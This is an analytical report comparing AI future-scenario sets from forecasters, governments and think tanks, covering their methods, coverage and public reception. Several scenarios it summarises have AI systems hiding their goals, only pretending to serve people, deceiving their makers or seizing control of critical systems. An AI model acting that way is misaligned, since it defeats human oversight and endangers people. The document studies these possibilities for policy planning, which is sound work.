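The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technology, tried combining scenarios with forecasting in a two-day workshop on AI in 2023. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 based on how fast AI advances, how many developers lead, and whether labs and countries cooperate. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. The organisers then matched about twenty of the most important with possible policies and wrote forecasting questions about them.

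This forced the organisers to define vague terms. They defined a "moderate catastrophe", for instance, as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The answers also quantified the expected effects of policy. The median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 percent or 68 percent, depending on whether governments adopted certain policies on AI hardware.

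That difference is suggestive at best. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative. A forecast that depends on a policy also does not necessarily show the policy's effect. Governments may adopt strict hardware rules because few companies can afford to compete, in which case the rules would not have kept the number low.

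One group wrote a story about a lasting pause in AI development. In it, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the scandal leads to a treaty. China, held back by export controls, has still not trained a model as good as GPT-4. Whether China would reach that level by 2026 makes a good forecasting question. Chinese companies passed it well before then, so anyone following the question would have known early that the story needed a different explanation for why China signs.

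*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a later method from RAND and Metaculus, connects this work to the choice of critical uncertainties. Forecasts of these forces are also the most valuable, because learning the answer could change what someone does.

### What the "2027" in AI 2027 meant

AI 2027 had numbers behind it, but its title showed only one. The year was the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the single most likely year. Many readers would expect a forecast's headline date to be the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For AI the two can be years apart, because progress can't arrive earlier than today but could be delayed for decades. An invented forecast made in 2025 shows the difference:

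| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| 2031 | 8% | 66% |
| 2032 | 6% | 72% |
| Later, with no year above 5% | 28% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has a higher probability. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. If the later arrivals came in 2045 on average, the mean would be about 2033. A forecaster could honestly call any of these dates a best guess, even though AGI has only a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027.

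The writers disclosed the gap at the time. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it, he put his own median and those of other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five possible futures. But the scenario's introduction called the story "our best guess", and people who knew only the title had no reason to look for a second date.

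On 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction of "AI 2027" "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that their median forecasts had been somewhat later than 2027 and that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built. The note suggests that the title was confusing people, or that they feared it would, but it doesn't show how many readers took the title to mean "probably by 2027".

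The mistake could be expensive. Under the invented forecast, AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, so a ministry that would lose 100 if it did has an expected loss of 20. The ministry should pay 10 to prevent that loss, but not 40. An official who took the title to mean that 2027 was more likely than not would pay either amount, because the expected loss would seem to be more than 50.

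## AI scenario sets from governments and think tanks

Governments and research institutes have mostly published sets of short AI scenarios, without a headline date. The sets vary some or all of these six uncertainties:

- The pace of capability growth is how quickly the best AI systems improve. It ranges from no further progress to an intelligence explosion.
- Concentration of control is how few companies or governments can build the most advanced systems.
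- The difficulty of keeping AI safe covers whether developers can make AI do what they intend and whether they can stop criminals from misusing it.
- Openness is whether developers publish the weights of their strong models.
- International rivalry, usually between the United States and China, ranges from shared rules to an arms race or a war.
- Adoption is how widely people and organisations use AI, and how much they let it do unsupervised.

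### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote its first set quickly for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024 but was first published in April 2025. After consulting more than 70 experts, officials chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. A morphological analysis cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

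The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026. Officials kept the method, rewrote all the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. The table puts each new scenario below the old ones it most resembles. Scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Set | Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
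| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
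| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

(Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its own text but 2 in the annex that compares the sets.)

Officials set each scale around what seemed plausible when they wrote, so scores from different years are not comparable. AI Disappoints, from 2023, and Slow Burn, from 2026, both score 1 for capability. In AI Disappoints, AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. In Slow Burn, it writes nearly all code by 2030 and beats experts at cybersecurity, but still struggles with open-ended work and original ideas. The most pessimistic scenario for AI progress in 2026 therefore assumed far more capable AI than the one in 2023.

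Adding job losses as a separate factor was the most useful change, because the 2023 set had treated them as part of how widely people use AI, and the two can move separately. A minister can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy to see how much depends on things other than the AI itself. In both, AI matches an average person at most intellectual tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced worker a month. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

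Augmented Growth also departs from the first set, which deliberately had no largely favourable scenario. Both sets assume that the British government adopts no new policies, so that departments can test their own ideas against each future. In 2023 the office reasoned that a good outcome would need government action. It added one in 2026 for balance, but the scenario is hard to reconcile with the assumption. In Augmented Growth, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain could hardly have joined that agreement without a new policy.

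The new set also no longer includes a scenario in which very fast progress stays under reliable human control, so a department that wants to plan for one has to write its own. Two of the 2023 scenarios had the highest capability score, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a safety score of 4. The office merged them into Take-Off, in which AI systems outperform experts at virtually all intellectual tasks from 2029, hide their goals and gain control of critical systems.

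The access axis has the same weakness in both years. It combines concentration with openness, running from a few companies with closed models to many companies with open ones, so it cannot represent a scenario in which two dominant companies publish their weights.

### Five beginnings and ten endings

Most scenario sets show different futures from the first year. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which the Brussels think tank published in 2025, instead gives each of its five scenarios a shared beginning and two endings:

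| Scenario | Beginning | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A shortage of good data slows progress | Investors leave, but cheap and modest AI spreads | Hackers strip the safeguards from an open-weight model |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | AI agents raise growth, and a European rival competes | The companies threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its rules |
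| Diplomacy | Accidents push governments to cooperate | A treaty licenses the most advanced AI | An American-Chinese pause starts to break down |
| Arms race | The United States and China start secret military projects | They go to war over Taiwan | A nuclear standoff leads to inspections and three rival blocs |
| Take-off | AI automates its own development | Self-improving AI brings abundance | AI has only pretended to serve people |

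The first ending of Plateau is an AI winter, a period when money and interest leave the field. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used, and the outcome depends on the result. If the run disappoints, AI shares collapse. If it works, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability four months later, and by December people have removed its protections.

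Diplomacy splits at a technical turning point, where either researchers find an accurate way to detect AI deception or the leading systems stop reasoning in text that people can read. Because the years before the split are the same, readers can see which event made the difference and ask whether a policy could affect it. The split works less well in Plateau, which explicitly assumes that AI hits a hard ceiling, because the second ending begins when FrontierAI breaks through that ceiling.

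A diagram arranges the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, though the centre says it did not define these dimensions precisely. It says researchers constructed the scenarios by starting with 25 factors and keeping nine that they could phrase as yes-or-no questions. One question was whether AI could make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, had a binding agreement to restrict advanced models.

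Nine such questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would make AI a national security priority only if AI research were automated. That judgment is debatable, since armies also want AI for drones and intelligence work. Twenty experts commented on the drafts, and their feedback led the team to add the ending in which the arms race stops short of war.

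### From a stall to superintelligence

Recent scenario sets disagree most sharply over how much attention to give futures in which AI advances fastest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota focus mostly on these futures in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). The report grew out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the government's Privy Council Office. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part.

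The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which makes 30 combinations. They picked five for 2030:

- In "AI Stall", AI is barely better than today but easier to control, and the main danger is misuse.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced but short of human level. Each system mostly does what its user wants, yet competition pushes people to hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose power.
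- In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors control superintelligent systems, and their rivalry could lead to an extremely fast and destructive war.
- In "Hyperpower", a single actor controls superintelligence and could impose a worldwide tyranny.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence, and it threatens human survival.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota are unusually open about how they chose their scenarios. They favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They left out AI at roughly human level because they expect that stage to be brief, since people could run many fast copies of such a system, which would soon produce superintelligence. They also consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if it comes soon, but kept two scenarios that depend on it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. A future that people are working towards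 deserves examination even if it probably can't happen, but a hurried reader could mistake its inclusion for a sign that control is feasible.

They argue that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper's four scenarios differ only in what AI can do, with progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. Each scenario has scores from 1 to 5 for nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and robotics, where 5 means roughly human level.

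The separate scores allow the paper to describe uneven progress, which it does in eight variants, two for each scenario. "Forgetful AI" reasons well but can't reliably retain what it learns on the job, and "Digital-Only AI" is capable on a computer but nearly useless in the physical world. Either could change the effect on employment without changing the overall pace of progress. If recent trends continued until mid-2030, AI would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 days, but would drive for only a day without human help.

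For the accelerating scenario, Hobbs and colleagues make each doubling of AI's time horizon 10 percent faster than the last, like the faster curve in AI 2027's original timelines model. This is less of a problem in the OECD paper, which presents the curve as one of four possibilities and does not use it to predict a date.

The stalled scenario is already out of date because it keeps AI at about the level of October 2025, when the analysis ended, and newer models have passed that level. AI could still stall, but only at a higher level. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had called a stall unlikely and included it to mark the edge of the range. By June 2026, the British set had no equivalent scenario.

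The OECD paper reports what the experts it consulted expected, though it gives no probabilities. Their views of 2030 fell between the slowing and continuing scenarios, although all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Some considered superintelligence by 2030 possible, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even in several decades. These views give readers a rough sense of likelihood that the other sets lack, but they come from interviews with only nine people.

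In a study of Europe's readiness conducted with the Centre for Future Generations, RAND (2025) instead gives 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window for AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful intellectual work, and says it could come earlier. Like RAND's Tool World and Agent World, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) focuses on the economy, combining advances in AI with trends in workers' skills.

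### How Global Trends treated AI

The longest series of government scenarios, *Global Trends*, was not about AI. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US director of national intelligence, published the first edition in 1997 and six more by 2021. It usually timed them for the start of a presidential term and looked 15 to 20 years ahead.

The first three editions treated computing mainly as information technology that would spread trade and ideas. The 2000 edition made science and technology one of its seven drivers, emphasizing information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology. For the 2008 edition, the council commissioned a study of six civilian technologies that could disrupt the world by 2025: treatments for ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and everyday objects connected to the internet. Batteries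 and connected devices changed whole industries, but clean coal did not. None of the six categories covered the language models that changed office work by 2025.

*Global Trends 2030*, published in December 2012, discussed robots and self-driving vehicles in a wider section on new technology. That autumn, a neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which helped start the current AI boom. The next edition, published in January 2017, listed AI among the main trends and warned that it and other automation could change industries faster than economies could adjust.

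*Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, made technology one of four structural forces, alongside population, the environment and economics. It had a discussion of AI and mentioned that general AI might one day match or exceed human understanding. Its five scenarios, however, depended on how severe global problems became, how countries and other actors dealt with each other, and what governments put first:

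- "Renaissance of Democracies" assumes that open societies led by the United States innovate faster than their rivals.
- "A World Adrift" assumes that international rules and institutions lose their force, with China in the strongest position but not dominant.
- "Competitive Coexistence" assumes that the United States and China compete for technology and influence but keep trading.
- "Separate Silos" assumes that globalisation breaks down into self-sufficient blocs.
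- "Tragedy and Mobilization" assumes that an environmental disaster causes a food crisis, after which Europe and China lead a worldwide response.

Technology affects who prospers in these futures, but none of them depends on AI taking over research or surpassing people. The analysis treats AI as a driver of change, while the stories leave it in the background. A general outlook also has to cover ageing populations and the climate, so it would be unfair to judge one as a forecast of AI. Still, the scenarios rest on a large, untested assumption that people will do most of the thinking in 2040.

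The next edition was due in 2025. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series. Her office said the draft violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Because the office did not publish the draft, outsiders could not check the accusation or see how the council's view of AI had changed since ChatGPT's release.

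### What the sets share

None of the main sets assigns probabilities to its scenarios, and few include superintelligence:

| Set | Published | Horizon | What varies | Futures | With superintelligence | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2040 | 2021 | 2040 | Global problems, relations between actors, government priorities | 5 | None | None |
| Government Office for Science, first set | April 2025 | 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, cooperation | 5 | None | None |
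| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | Up to 2032 | Speed and concentration, based on nine questions | 5, with 10 endings | 1 | Considered and rejected |
| OECD | February 2026 | 2030 | Capability | 4, with 8 variants | 1 variant | None, but gives experts' views |
| CIGI | 2026 | 2030 | Capability, control, number of developers | 5 | 3 | None, but calls some futures unlikely |
| Government Office for Science, second set | June 2026 | 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, job losses, cooperation | 5 | 1 comes close | Outside its scope |

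Only the OECD and CIGI sets explicitly describe superintelligence by 2030. Take-off, from the Centre for Future Generations, also includes it but runs to 2032. The British Take-Off falls just short of the usual definition of superintelligence, because its AI beats experts at virtually everything but has a large advantage only in certain fields.

Treating the scenarios in each set as equally likely would be especially misleading here. It would put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 60 percent in the CIGI set and about 8 percent across the OECD's twelve scenarios and variants, only because CIGI's organisers were looking for neglected security risks and the OECD team was describing a range of AI abilities.

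In all four recent projects, the fastest futures come about because AI speeds up AI research. Three of them also make rivalry between the United States and China a main reason developers neglect safety. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projects share people and sources. Cass-Beggs, who used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did da Mota, Hobbs, Docherty and two AI 2027 writers. The British office cites the OECD paper and describes the robots in its Take-Off scenario in almost the same words as the OECD's accelerating scenario.

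## Coverage, and which AI futures get written and read

The recent AI scenario sets share advisers and sources, so a future that the advisers overlooked could be missing from all of them. This is a problem of coverage, which is how much of the range of relevant futures a scenario set represents.

Coverage is a property of the whole set of scenarios, so it can't be judged by checking each one for plausibility and internal consistency. The regulator's four futures are all plausible and internally consistent, but in every one Taiwan keeps making chips. If a blockade stopped the supply in 2029, the regulator would have no scenario for it.

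### Measuring a whole set

In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) want the scenarios in a set to be plausible, clearly different from each other, and together as complete as possible. Other criteria are whether the set includes extremes, would surprise its users, and matters to their decision. A team can measure how different and how extreme the scenarios are once it has described each one as a combination of factors.

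In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) require every state of every factor to appear in at least one scenario. Their method scores all combinations of states for consistency, then looks for the smallest group of highly consistent ones that meets this requirement. They illustrate it with an imaginary Finnish electricity seller that faces six uncertain factors, such as the price of electricity and how often customers leave. Three factors have four possible states and three have three, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, but four scenarios are enough to include every state.

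A set of scenarios can satisfy this rule and still miss most of the combinations. Suppose a scenario covers every future that differs from it in at most two of the six factors. Changing one factor gives 15 other futures and changing two gives 93, so each scenario covers 109, including itself. Four scenarios then cover at most 436 futures, or 25 percent of the total, leaving at least 1,292 that differ from every scenario in three or more factors. Some of those are inconsistent, so a team should count only the combinations that pass its consistency check.

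The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides its factors. If the electricity seller split each three-state factor into four states, the same four scenarios would cover only 15 percent. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* (Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, 2025) points out that scenario probabilities have the same weakness, and that planners have no widely established criteria for choosing a final set of scenarios. The percentage also leaves out any factor that the team didn't list.

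Teams that mainly want a varied set of scenarios can choose the ones that differ most from each other. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) does this while allowing for disagreement about what counts as different. Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that such methods can leave out a state that participants thought relevant.

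*Scenario search* (2025) compares an optimisation method with scenario matrices, generic archetypes and clustering. The optimised sets of scenarios could be more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than the others, but the test used a simple computer model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Researchers can run such a model thousands of times to see which outcomes a set misses, but they can't do this with the future of AI.

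Climate researchers can at least examine many existing scenarios. *Exposing blind spots in the carbon budget space* reports that the literature concentrates on certain carbon budgets, the amounts of carbon dioxide that people can still emit. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, found that the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios were less diverse than they could have been. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, judged six major global sets more favourably, but warned that covering more futures can also add scenarios that largely repeat each other.

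Surprise and relevance depend on the user. To measure surprise, a team could ask managers which futures they expect before showing them the scenarios, then count the scenarios nobody named. To test relevance, it could ask whether any scenario would change the decision. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) look for futures that differ from each other and expose weaknesses in a policy.

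### Who has the time to write

Detailed scenarios take a lot of work. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work. Few people can do that much work without funding, so funders probably influence which futures get written, though this is hard to show from outside.

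The effect of the writers' backgrounds is easier to see. Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, Eli Lifland had researched AI robustness, Thomas Larsen had done safety research and founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean had been an AI policy fellow. None of their five supporting studies covers politics, although the ending depends on what governments do. Kokotajlo says the team asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and went with a best guess. In the story, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo cautions against reading much into that.

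Kokotajlo also thinks many people at AI companies expect something like AI 2027 but are too busy building it to write about it. Others may stay silent because critics can hold them to a written prediction. If he is right about what these insiders expect, their scenarios would mostly add detail to a future other people have already described.

Detailed hopeful scenarios were scarce in 2025. Kokotajlo called AI 2027's slowdown ending the most comprehensive positive vision in existence, even though a small group ends up with most of the power. He was judging his own team's work, but the alternatives he discussed were much vaguer. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" has no dates and assumes that developers have already made AI safe. A blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman gives dates but, in Kokotajlo's view, doesn't explain in any detail how to make AI safe or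 who would control it. Plan A has since filled part of this gap.

Uneventful futures still seem rare, perhaps because they give a writer little to describe. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, change comes gradually because companies need security reviews and staff training before they can use AI properly. Yet both of the scenario's endings include a dramatic event.

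### A scenario that moved share prices

Critics suspect that readers favor drama, a clear villain and a near date. The best test so far is a financial scenario, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which the newsletter Citrini Research and Alap Shah published on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI agents, the workers stop spending, and borrowers default. Unemployment passes 10 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38 percent. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". According to FXStreet's *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026), the piece soon had more than 22 million views on the social network X.

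On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*, describes this as a reaction to the scenario, but the prices of individual shares suggest at least two causes:

| Company | Named in the scenario | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | Yes | 7.2% |
| DoorDash | Yes | 6.6% |
| Mastercard | Yes | About 6% |
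| Uber | Yes | More than 4% |
| IBM | No | 13% |

The Daily Upside's *Fears of a Hypothetical 2028 Trigger AI Anxiety* links IBM's fall, its worst in 25 years, to a separate event, Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, the old language that IBM's mainframes depend on. IBM's fall also pulled down the Dow, as DIGIT notes, so the scenario can't explain the whole drop in the index.

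The scenario probably lowered the share prices of the companies it named, since traders mentioned it that day as a reason for the falls. But Citrini had picked those companies because they looked vulnerable to AI agents, so investors with the same worry might have sold the shares anyway. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares the returns on shares of AI-exposed companies from 23 to 25 February with their expected returns. It concludes that investors distinguished between business models and did not sell everything mechanically. This is evidence against a blind panic, but a three-day window can't separate the scenario's effect from that of the week's other news.

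Analysts thought the market had been ready to fall. In ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), Heath Terry of Citi says that few investors had strong convictions about AI, so a doomsday scenario was enough to make some sell. Bank of America compared the episode to a bank run started by a false rumour. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who took it for news. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he had not expected such a large reaction, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*.

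Laks Ganapathi, founder of the research firm Unicus, told Lichtenberg that her firm had produced a very similar note in mid-January. It predicted high unemployment in the second half of 2026, two years sooner than Citrini's crisis, but it did not become a sensation. So drama and a near date are not enough to make a forecast famous. Citrini already had a large following, named the companies that would lose, and presented its story as a document from the future. The story didn't need an obvious villain, because the damage comes from a loop in which layoffs reduce spending and weak spending leads to more layoffs.

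AI 2027 also has a villain, an AI that deceives its makers, along with a near date in its title and engaging prose by Scott Alexander. Sun describes it as so viral that it became an event in itself, a description that would not fit the official scenario sets. A proper comparison would need readership figures for both and would have to account for the audience Alexander's blog already had.

### Futures in which a government can act

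Officials have good reason to prefer futures that their own decisions could change. The Centre for Future Generations, which writes for European policymakers, discarded combinations that it thought didn't matter for policy. Applied strictly, though, this rule would remove any future in which a small country has no influence over AI, even though that country's government may badly need to prepare for it.

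The existing scenario sets only partly support the suspicion. Britain's first set had no largely favourable future, and every scenario gave departments a problem to work on. But Canadian officials took part in the CIGI workshop, and three of its five futures contain a superintelligence that Canada would probably have little say over.

### When attention is deserved

People may also read a scenario because it is good. Readers of AI 2027 had reason to take Kokotajlo seriously. In his 2021 post, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI models that reason step by step. AI 2027 also mentions that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, and it quotes a recommendation from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who said that nobody has a crystal ball but valued the scenario for raising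 important questions.

Danger is another good reason to give a scenario attention. Sensible readers may spend more time on an unlikely catastrophe than on a more likely future of slow change, but the number of scenarios about the catastrophe, or of people reading them, is not evidence that it is likely.

The case for Citrini's quality is weaker. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that demand for software engineers was 11 percent higher than a year earlier, and that limits on energy and computing power would slow AI down. Linas objected in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the scenario would require the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has and every counteracting force to fail at once.

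On the Thursday after the scenario came out, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its workforce by 40 percent, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited AI. Block's shares rose nearly 14 percent the next day. This fits the start of Citrini's story, in which companies gain by replacing people, but it is not evidence for the economic collapse described later in the scenario.

### Prizes, rival plans and workshops

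The AI Futures Project has tried to get people to write about more kinds of future. Its contest for alternatives to AI 2027 offered thousands of dollars in prizes, but only about 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor. He marked one down because superintelligence took over too abruptly, and another because a speech by the Pope led to global governance. Both objections are reasonable, but judges who score plausibility by their own expectations will tend to favour futures like the one they have already written.

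In July 2026 Larsen called for many competing scenarios, some predictive and some recommending a policy. He argued that most plans for advanced AI are so abstract that their contradictions stay hidden. His candidates include an indefinite halt, a version of Plan A that begins with domestic regulation, treaties modelled on arms reduction to limit the number of AI chips, and a single international project, named after the physics laboratory CERN, to develop the most advanced AI.

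These scenarios would cover more policies, but all of those policies are responses to a possible intelligence explosion. Futures in which AI advances slowly would still get little attention.

Writing workshops take much less time. In the ones Kokotajlo describes, participants spend three hours writing a scenario and another hour reading each other's. At one event the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast AI advanced. This arrangement also makes it easy to see which speeds nobody has written about. The event's rules kept Kokotajlo from posting the scenarios online, so they did not add to the range of scenarios the public can read.

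Kokotajlo also encourages people to accept AI 2027 up to the point where they disagree, and then write their own continuation. This saves a newcomer months of research, but every version starts from the same premises. Sun planned an open half-day workshop in San Francisco for people without special expertise. Participants could limit themselves to one subject, such as jobs or US-China relations. A teacher or a nurse might think of a factor that no AI researcher had listed.

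## Games, fiction and language models as sources of scenarios

When analysts write a scenario together, they decide what every government and company in it does. In a game, separate players make those decisions, and they can lie to each other, refuse a deal or misread a threat. Analysts can also look to fiction and language models for events they would not have thought of themselves.

### One session of Intelligence Rising

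Since 2018, researchers in Oxford and Cambridge have been developing Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version for eight players. Two play the American president and secretary of defense, and two play their Chinese counterparts. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and at the Chinese company Tencent.

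A turn starts with negotiation. The American president might ask Alphabet to keep a new system secret, while Alphabet's chief executive wants to sell it abroad. The players then choose their actions, some public and some private. They can regulate a product, poach a rival's researchers, spy or sign an agreement.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which each technology becomes available only after the ones before it. Every organisation has a few units of "talent" to divide between projects, and rolls one die for each unit. If a project succeeds when at least one die shows a six, three units would give a 42 percent chance of success (1 − (5/6)³) and six units would give 67 percent. Tencent could assign half as much talent as Alphabet and still finish first. If both work in secret, neither knows how close the other is to finishing.

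The designers later tightened the rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which four teams commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator works out all the results at once. Each team has a budget, scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and only two policy actions a turn. An American team that uses one on chip exports and the other on a strike at home has none left for a safety treaty. This limit reflects leaders' limited attention, which people who write scenarios at a desk can easily overlook.

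The game also allows surprises, which AI 2027's method of always writing the most likely next step tends to exclude. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening. One early game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a population kept mostly content by a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed that AGI existed, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

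At the end the facilitator reveals whatever was still secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they thought were wrong.

### What the facilitators noticed

In the first games with a technology tree, players almost always kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had caused trouble and the benefit of the next one was unclear. Avin and colleagues also found that outcomes were rarely good for every player unless they cooperated on safety. Players reached agreements more easily when they began talks early or when everyone recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion. When they faced a common threat, players sometimes forgave earlier spying and sabotage.

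Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover a longer record of 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside specialist questioned the three senior facilitators, who reported that races were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

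Some of these findings follow from the game's design. The game puts players in a race and exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so a harmful race is the expected result. It also assumes fast progress, which the designers say they point out in every debriefing. The agreements are more informative, because players reached them even though the set-up encouraged competition. But the evidence comes from the memories of three people who helped design the game and also decided what happened in it.

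Independent research supports role-play as a way to predict what people will do in a conflict. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices forecast badly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Groups who took the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the decisions that the real parties had made. This supports using a game to explore how Beijing might respond to an American offer. It is much weaker support for using one to predict when AI will automate research, since that doesn't depend only on how people bargain.

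Players also introduce distortions. The same review mentions experiments in which people interpreted identical briefing material differently depending on their assigned role. An analyst can learn from this, because real negotiators also misread evidence in their own favour, but it becomes a problem when players know little about their roles. Avin and colleagues found that most people had some idea of what an American president cares about but far less idea of what the head of an AI lab cares about.

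### Two other kinds of game

The AI Futures Project's exercise, which its team also used while writing AI 2027, starts much closer to superintelligence. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, sets the opening in January 2028, when an American company has an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Each turn takes half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays any role not assigned to a player and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

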